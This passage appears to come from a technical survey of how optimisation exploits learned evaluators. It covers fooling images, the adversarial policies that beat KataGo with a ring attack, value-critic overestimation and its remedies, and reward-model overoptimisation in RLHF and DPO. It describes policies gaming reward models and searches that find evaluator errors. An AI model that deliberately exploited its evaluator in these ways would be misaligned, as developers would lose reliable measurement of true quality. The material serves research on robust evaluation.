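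Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar with their fooling images, adding them to the training data under a label of their own. This failed on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, when a quarter of the training images were fooling images, the search still found new ones that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. On the larger classifier, one round lowered the median confidence for new fooling images from 88% to 12%. But that classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the image generator. It put 45 of 70 pictures made with the same kind of generator into the fooling class, although people had bred those pictures into recognisable images. The improvement may therefore have depended on the next search using the same generator.

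Defences have often done poorly in independent checks. According to Ford and colleagues, researchers had published hundreds of papers on defences by 2019, but only one, on adversarial training, had robustness figures that a third party confirmed. Even that method remained sensitive to slightly larger changes. Several of the failed defences only made it harder for an attack to calculate a useful direction and did not reduce errors in random noise.

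Tseng, McLean and colleagues still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Researchers were still studying the causes in 2026. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns the vulnerability of convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes between causes. The problem is evidently still open, but neither this research nor the 2024 list shows how well the best-defended classifiers of 2026 perform.

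### What carries over to evaluators

The argument from classifiers to evaluators starts from the premise that a learned model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be badly wrong on inputs that a search can reach. This premise applies well to reward models, which, like classifiers, are neural networks fitted to labelled examples and tested on similar examples. The distances used for images don't carry over, because a text is a sequence of separate tokens, and a word can't be shifted by 1/255 as a pixel value can. But an output can still vary in many ways, and a search can combine changes that each raise the score slightly. Researchers have also searched directly for token sequences that reward models score highly.

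Independently trained classifiers also share errors, and evaluators should too if they learn from similar data. LLM judges can also share errors. Agreement between two evaluators is then weaker evidence than it seems. But errors often failed to transfer between classifiers. AlexNet, another well-known classifier, gave the same label to only 20.7% of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues produced with GoogLeNet. A second evaluator could therefore catch many exploits if the policy never trains against it.

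A search can also include the second evaluator in its target. Nguyen and colleagues searched against the average confidence of three classifiers with different designs, and still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels. The search did not rely on errors happening to transfer between classifiers, because it selected directly for images that scored well on all three together.

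The history of classifier defences also supports the premise that correcting known errors leaves others for a new search to find. A developer who has retrained a reward model on last month's exploits should therefore test it with a new search, because testing it on the old exploits will tend to overstate the improvement.

### How training a policy differs from an attack

Training a policy and attacking a classifier are different kinds of search, and this is the weakest point in the argument from one to the other. An attacker can set any pixel to any value and design a separate change for every image. A policy can find exploits only among the outputs it samples, and it uses one set of weights for all prompts, so training favours exploits that work on many prompts.

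The policy also usually has less information than an attacker. Many attacks on classifiers use the weights, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning normally receives only a score for each finished answer. (Some algorithms in robotics follow the gradient of the value critic, which makes them much more like an attack.) Having only scores slows the search but doesn't prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues needed only confidence scores to fool a small classifier, though they could query it with little compute and as often as they liked.

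Most research on classifier robustness is about whether small changes to a real image can cause an error. A policy also has the freedom to move far from any correct answer, unless developers add a penalty that limits this. An evaluator could therefore score good answers correctly after every small edit and still overrate an answer that is entirely wrong. A person who reads such an answer may spot the error more easily than one caused by a small edit.

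The largest difference between attacking a classifier and training a policy against one is what counts as success. An attack succeeds only when it causes an error, whereas training rewards any increase in the policy's score, and better answers may be the easier way to increase it. As in the earlier arithmetic, what matters is how easily the policy can find exploits compared with good answers that also score highly. A classifier that fails under nearly every attack could therefore still be a useful target for a limited amount of training. Attacks reveal which errors exist, but the risk in training also depends on whether the policy finds those errors before it finds genuine improvements, and on how long training continues after the improvements run out.

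Selection can produce exploits without any intent to attack, as it did when the evolutionary algorithm produced fooling images. Intent would matter if it made the search more efficient. A policy that could predict how its evaluator works might directly find an exploit that random variation would take a very long time to reach.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

Experiments on the board game Go come closer to training a policy than attacks on images do. The attacker is itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning, it can only play legal moves, and it has no access to the target network's weights. The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Its network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from a position, so it contains a value critic. KataGo then searches ahead. The amount of search is usually measured in visits per move, which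 is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position while planning its moves. It started from random weights and would have learned little from losing every game to KataGo at full strength, so they first matched it against an early version, then moved on to later versions and deeper search as its results improved.

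The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It exploited a flaw in how KataGo decided when to pass, and these passes ended games early. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that prevented them, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the corrected version, and the new adversary used a quite different method. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. With KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, well above the level of the best human players, this adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the corrected one. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary played Go badly in every other respect and lost to human amateurs.

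KataGo's estimates during these games show how large an evaluator's error can be. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A person can see the danger much earlier. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

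Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves by predicting how KataGo would respond, and a player that loses to amateurs would normally have no chance against either program. Human players have since used the ring method successfully against several other strong programs.

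### Defending the Go program

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against an updated version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same method.

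Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was this same training on attack positions, but KataGo had received over twice as much of it. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Some Go researchers had suspected that the convolutional design caused the weakness.

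In each case they trained new adversaries against the finished, frozen defender. The table gives the share of games that an adversary won.

| Defender | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
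| After nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, against the final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from an adversary that used a new method, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit. All the other adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. A person would find the variations almost identical and equally easy to stop, but each defender had learned to handle only the versions it had encountered. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself that share its weaknesses.

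The defences did learn to resist fixed adversaries, and this took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But the newly trained adversary that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if new attacks can be generated with less computing power.

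These Go results probably look worse than the usual case of training against an evaluator. KataGo was so much stronger than the adversary that the adversary could earn reward almost only by exploiting KataGo's errors. A policy that can still improve its answers can also earn reward by giving better ones. The adversary could also query KataGo's network before every move, whereas a language model in training normally receives a score only after it has answered.

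Another difference, which makes Go look safer than the usual case, is that the adversary's reward came from the rules of the game, which determine who won. KataGo's misjudgements helped the adversary only when they made KataGo lose. A policy trained on a reward model's score gains from a misjudgement directly, even if nothing later confirms it.

### Whether more computation helps

A classifier normally answers after a single pass through the network, but KataGo can search for longer before each move, so the Go experiments can test whether extra computation at the time of use protects a flawed network. It helps to some extent, since the ring adversary's win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, and the 95% interval for the final one is about 58% to 84%. At ten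 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

Extra search helped a program much more if it had already been through adversarial training. After nine rounds of that training, increasing search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the newly trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, and training that adversary further at 4,096 visits didn't overcome the defence. The final adversary in the series, which had more training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the protection depended on how much effort went into the attack.

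The benefit is probably limited because KataGo's search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring in all of them, looking at more positions helps only once the search reaches the capture. An LLM judge that reasons for longer before giving a grade has a similar problem, since the same network writes every step of the reasoning. But the rules of the game can correct KataGo if it looks far enough ahead, whereas a judge assessing an explanation of a contract has nothing to correct it unless it can check the answer against something outside itself, such as the text of the statute.

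## Value critics and the bias of taking the maximum

The Go adversaries attacked a frozen network, but in many algorithms for robotics and game-playing, the critic keeps learning while the policy optimises against it. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so small errors can grow. But the agent can also try actions, and the results can correct the critic's errors.

### The actor-critic loop

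Suppose an agent controls a simulated four-legged robot and earns reward for moving forward. The state s is the robot's posture and speed, and the action a is the set of forces at its joints. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent will earn if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1.

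The agent acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The algorithm then computes a target for the critic:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The algorithm moves Q(s, a) closer to y, then moves the policy (the "actor") towards actions with higher estimates. The new policy may choose a different a′, which changes the critic's next targets.

Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before a long task has finished, but it also passes errors back to earlier steps. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the critic values the next step at 20, the target is 19. If the next step was really worth 10, the target should have been 10. The error of 10 becomes an error of 9 one step earlier, and can become 8.1 the step before that.

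### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options and 0.85 with three, and it grows more slowly as options are added.

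*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and the chosen option's true value can't be higher than the best option's.

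The bias is largest when the options are equally good. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their figures, it falls from 0.85 for three equally good options to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If a critic overrates every action by the same amount, choosing the highest estimate adds no further bias.

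With ten equally good actions, the curse makes the forecast too high but does not harm the choice. The choice suffers when the critic estimates some actions more accurately than others, because taking the maximum favours actions with uncertain estimates. Suppose there is also an eleventh action that is worth 1, and the critic estimates it perfectly. There is still an 82% chance that at least one of the ten worthless actions scores higher.

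Smith and Winkler propose correcting the bias by combining each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. This removes the bias if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim asks where one would get them.

### How bootstrapping spreads the bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same effect in Q-learning thirteen years before it had this name. Q-learning has no separate policy. It assumes that the agent will take whichever action has the highest estimate, so the target is

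y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by an average of

c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the target is too high by γc.

Thrun and Schwartz considered a task with a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The last action before the goal is worth 1, and the action before that should be worth γ. If taking the maximum adds c, the earlier action is valued at γ(1 + c). This exceeds 1 when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), and the agent then rates a position two steps from the goal above one right beside it. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is about 0.067, so learning should fail for any γ above about 0.94. Longer tasks need much more accurate estimates. For a path of 60 steps, the largest tolerable error in their worst-case analysis is about 0.009.

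In their experiments with a simulated robot, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no sequence of actions could earn more than 1. To see how this can happen, suppose every state offers the ten worthless actions and every update brings fresh errors. The bias B then settles where B = γ(B + 1.54), at about 14 for γ = 0.9 and about 152 for γ = 0.99. If every value were inflated equally, the ranking of actions, and therefore the policy, would not change. In practice some states and actions are inflated more than others, and the policy moves towards them.

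### Taking the lower of two estimates

Actor-critic algorithms for robots usually don't compute a maximum, because the possible forces at a joint are continuous. Instead, they calculate which small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, then shift the policy that way. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that under some basic assumptions this also leads to overestimation. They then trained a standard algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), on two simulated walking robots and found that the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the rewards the policy went on to earn.

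Their own algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

The idea of a second critic comes from van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning*. In the example with ten worthless actions, the first critic's estimate for the action it rates highest averages 1.54. A second critic with independent errors gives the same action an average estimate of 0. Double Q-learning uses the second estimate, while TD3 uses the lower of the two, which averages slightly below 0.

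In practice, critics learn from the same experience and the same targets, so they aren't independent and overrate some of the same actions. This is why Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimating values to overestimating them. A policy favours overrated actions but tends to avoid underrated ones, so their low values rarely enter later targets.

They tested the second critic's contribution by removing it from the full algorithm. The table shows each robot's average reward at the end of training, over ten runs.

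| Simulated robot | Full TD3 | Without the minimum of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum greatly improved results on Ant but gave no useful improvement on HalfCheetah. Overestimation can evidently ruin a policy, but it doesn't always. TD3 also adds a little random noise to a′ when it computes the target. This averages the estimate over nearby actions, so a narrow peak in the critic's estimates has less effect on the target.

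In 2026, researchers were still adjusting how much caution to apply, but the 1993 explanation of overestimation had not changed. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) calculates how large a penalty on uncertain estimates must be to prevent overestimation. The required penalty depends on the critic's greatest uncertainty about any state and action. The calculation assumes that errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, which excludes the rare, very large errors discussed earlier. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a random correction that scales with the critic's estimated standard deviation, and aims for a moderate bias that cancels the overestimation.

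### Learning with and without real outcomes

Suppose a critic values an action at 8 when it is worth 2. An online agent, which acts while it learns, will probably take the action and receive less reward than the critic predicted. The critic then trains on that result and lowers its estimate. Optimisation thus helps correct the critic, because it leads the agent to collect data on actions the critic overestimates.

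This correction has limits. The agent has to experience the bad outcome at least once, which may be unacceptable if the robot is real. An underrated action may never be tried, so pessimistic errors last longer than optimistic ones. Correction also doesn't always keep up with new errors. Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation in agents that were collecting fresh experience throughout.

An offline agent learns from a fixed record of what other agents did. If it overrates an action that isn't in the record, nothing in its training will correct the estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) identifies this missing correction as the central difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an addition to the older problem: taking the maximum still selects optimistic errors and bootstrapping still spreads them,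 but now the chosen action may also be absent from the data.

Kumar and colleagues compared several methods on recorded data, including SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard actor-critic algorithm designed for online use. They scored performance on a scale where 0 roughly matches random behaviour and 100 an expert.

| Simulated robot | SAC, random data | SAC, expert data | Imitation, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data |
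|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.5 | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Hopper | 11.3 | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d | 4.1 | −0.3 | 125.7 | 153.9 |

SAC did worse with an expert's data than with data from random behaviour on all three robots, even though copying the expert would have scored over 100. This is probably because an expert's data contains few bad actions, so the critic has little evidence that they are bad. Data from random behaviour covers more of the alternatives.

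### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the critic's training that lowers its estimates for actions the policy might favour and raises them for actions in the record. In the main version, the critic minimises

α × [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × (squared error against the usual targets)

The sum runs over all possible actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two actions, a recorded one with an estimate of 5 and an untried one with an estimate of 8. The bracket is then 8.05 − 5 = 3.05, and training can reduce it by lowering the 8 or raising the 5. If the untried action had an estimate of 2, the bracket would be only 0.05. The penalty therefore falls mostly on untried actions with higher estimates than the recorded ones.

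Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is no higher than the true value. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the record. They also compared estimated with actual values on three tasks, and conservative Q-learning's estimates stayed below the true value on each, while the alternatives tended to overestimate. Those alternatives included taking the minimum over a group of critics, so the remedy in TD3 wasn't enough without fresh data.

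Conservative Q-learning made its largest gains on mixed data. On Hopper data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, while imitation scored 10.1 and SAC 5.6. With 1% of the usual Atari data, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two rival methods. With 10% of the data, though, a rival method did better on two of the five Atari games.

Kumar and colleagues showed that the method is equivalent to maximising reward, as estimated from the record, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. For each state, the size of the departure is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 over the new policy's actions, where π is the new policy and π₀ the recorded behaviour. If an action makes up one in a thousand of the recorded choices and the new policy always takes it, this measure is 999, while the KL divergence is only 6.9 nats. The penalty therefore discourages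 actions that are rare in the record much more strongly than a KL penalty does, whether those actions are exploits or real discoveries.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general principle as subtracting from each estimate an amount that is large where data are scarce. The resulting guarantee requires good coverage only of the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The method will not find the best action if the data do not include it.

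Lowering value estimates too far also causes problems. *RankQ* (2026) points out that the penalty has no lower limit, so prolonged training can push estimates for unfamiliar actions far down and distort the directions in which the policy learns. A later variant, Cal-QL, limits this suppression. *SMAC* (2026) still describes value errors as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. It sorts the remedies into keeping the policy close to the data, restricting which actions can enter the targets, and lowering estimates for unfamiliar actions.

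Another approach, which Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993, is to build targets from longer runs of actual rewards and rely less on estimates. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a method of this kind to recorded data. This approach can replace some of the critic's estimates with real rewards, but only for actions that were taken.

### Designs that fool a model

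Selection can exploit a learned model without any bootstrapping. In offline design optimisation, engineers have a record of past designs and their measured scores, and want to find a better design without building and testing any during the search. The obvious method is to train a network to predict the score, then follow its gradient to a design with a higher prediction. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested this method on seven tasks, including the design of robot bodies, proteins and superconductors.

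The reported result for each task was the true score of the best of the 128 most promising designs. This is a generous test, because 127 of the designs could be exploits without affecting the result. Even so, in designing the body of a four-legged robot, gradient ascent reached only 0.293, while the best design already in the record scored 0.565.

However, it beat the best recorded design on five of the seven tasks. It scored 0.977 against 0.439 for DNA sequences eight letters long, of which only 65,536 exist. It scored 0.518 against 0.399 for superconductors, but this is weaker evidence because the "true" score came from another learned model, and the two models may share some errors.

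Trabucco and colleagues' remedy resembles both adversarial training and conservative Q-learning. During training, they run 50 steps of gradient ascent from recorded designs to find designs the model may overestimate, then lower its predictions for those and raise them for the recorded designs. Their method averaged 0.985 on a scale that combines all seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.829 for taking the minimum over several models. On the four-legged robot, taking the minimum still did worse than the best recorded design.

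The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. A longer or different search could leave that region, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover such a search.

A frozen reward model has much the same problem as these design models. A language model in training does try out its exploits, but the only feedback it gets is the reward model's score. If training uses a value critic, the critic learns to predict that score more accurately, including for exploits. Trying an exploit therefore reinforces the mistake, unless someone collects fresh judgements of the new answers and retrains the reward model on them.

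## Reward models: the measured rise and fall of true quality

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, published by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in 2017, showed the danger of training against a frozen reward model. They trained agents on a reward predictor fitted to comparisons between short clips of behaviour, and normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

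Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a similar failure with text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

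Each point on such a curve requires many human judgements, so measuring how the curve depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of data is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with another model.

### A gold evaluator in place of people

The gold evaluator was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. For each prompt, the base policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold evaluator labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept 10% for testing. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The policy never received the gold score, but the researchers could compute it at every stage.

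The gold evaluator is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the way human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

The table shows which answer best-of-n returned for one riddle from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy had 12 million parameters.

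| Samples (n) | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but increasing the number to a hundred led to a wrong one. The gold score for a single question jumps like this, but the average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

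### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the base policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to each set of runs, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves true quality, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains.

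Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that explains the square root. If the true worth of the base policy's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within a given KL divergence of the base policy can gain more than σ√(2 × KL) on average. Even a perfect evaluator would therefore give diminishing returns per nat of KL divergence.

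The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. At 60,000 samples it falls to about 1.16. It returns to zero only at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n with a proxy like this would waste a lot of computation long before it made the answers worse than the base policy's.

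Reinforcement learning can go much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again only for illustration, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, and returns to zero at about 148 nats. The peak's position is very sensitive to the coefficients because their ratio is in an exponent. Lowering β by a tenth, to 0.36, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35. To stop training at the predicted peak, a developer would need to know both coefficients precisely.

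Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in true quality, which they think is probably wrong. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the score developers can see in practice.

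### What moved the peak

As the proxy reward models grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size. A larger reward model therefore helped mainly by delaying the fall in true quality, and the peak was later and higher.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the average test loss from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed nearly as much data as smaller ones to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding contradicts some of their other internal results and may be specific to the set-up.

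They found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one from a larger version of the experiment, with a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data can't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for this proxy, though √(ln M) fits the larger proxies better. If the peak were simply proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. Their experiments selected or reweighted stored answers without training a policy, so this law is untested for reinforcement learning.

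Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, presumably because its answers were better to begin with. The result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from only two sizes of a model that is weak by current standards.

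A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score, so it acted like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings, and other work gives more reason to use KL penalties.

Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n by divergence is misleading, because reinforcement learning uses so many more nats. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

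The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. If developers retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced points along the way, and α and β stay the same each time, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. In the illustrative case above, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a peak of 1.8. Gao and colleagues derived this result from simplifying assumptions they did not test, and it must fail for large k because the formula breaks down over short distances.

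### Reading Goodhart's variants into the coefficients

Gao and colleagues connect α with the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and β with the extremal one. In their simple model of the regressional case, the real share of any gain in the proxy score is

variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

If the true objective and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true objective, however far optimisation goes. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the difference between the proxy's slope and α to this steady loss, and β mostly to the extremal effect that makes true quality fall.

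*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of what such a fall in true quality might consist of. A reward model had unintentionally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An apology may belong in some good answers, but a policy can add one to any answer.

The division between α and β is an interpretation of fitted curves, because Gao and colleagues did not measure noise and unfamiliar outputs separately. For reinforcement learning, α isn't the initial slope either. The causal variant would also look much like the regressional one in these data. The formulas are useful for prediction whether or not the interpretation is right.

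### The gold evaluator is also a model

The riddle shows the main weakness of the design. The gold evaluator scored the incorrect answer, "a pothole", at 0.55 and the correct answer, "a sponge", at 0.48, so the result from 30,000 samples got a higher gold score than the result from ten.

One such case matters little for measuring how a proxy departs from the evaluator that labelled its data, but it matters more for estimating when people would start to notice a decline. The gold evaluator and the proxies were all GPT-3-type models, so they may share errors. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. If the policy finds an output that both the proxy and the gold evaluator overrate, the gold curve keeps rising. The measured peak would then come too late, and if the gold evaluator overrated such outputs badly enough, no peak would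 appear.

The labels were also unusually clean, because the gold evaluator was always consistent. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels by drawing each preference at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The peaks still followed √(ln M), though slightly less closely. But random noise like this is easier to average out than a bias that all raters share.

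Problems can also arise while average performance is improving. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies trained on learned visual rewards and measures outcomes from the simulator's own record of events. The task success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common, so a developer watching only for a decline in overall success would have missed it.

### Training directly on preferences

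Some methods have no separate reward model, and one might hope that they would escape the problem. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimisation). It starts from the formula for the tilted policy, which gives the best policy for a given reward, and reads it backwards to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. Up to a constant for each prompt, that implicit reward is

β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

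where β is once more the weight of the KL penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy until the implicit rewards fit the recorded choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarisation. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, and about the same as that of a quadratic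 in the square root of KL divergence.

With a weak KL constraint, the policies were at their best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, so the later fall in true quality isn't ordinary overfitting from seeing the same examples too often. Correcting for length, a familiar bias of preference data, changed the trade-off but did not remove the fall.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to preference data leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the base policy gives three answers equal probability. One rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives A and B 50% each fits the data perfectly, as does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences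 absent from the data.

A reward model trained on the same comparisons would have just as little information about C, but a developer can test it before training a policy on it. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so an error about C immediately changes what the system writes. The evidence for the fall in quality is limited because it uses GPT-4's preferences in place of people's, as is common, and because the models were small.

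### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the fall

Developers would like to know how a reward model will perform before they optimise against it. Benchmarks measure how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between this accuracy and the policy's win rate for the implicit rewards in DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but it disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

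For ordinary reward models, the relationship between accuracy and policy quality is stronger but still loose, as Wen and colleagues showed in experiments with randomly flipped labels. Testing the reward models on answers from the model that would be optimised did not reliably strengthen it. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n.

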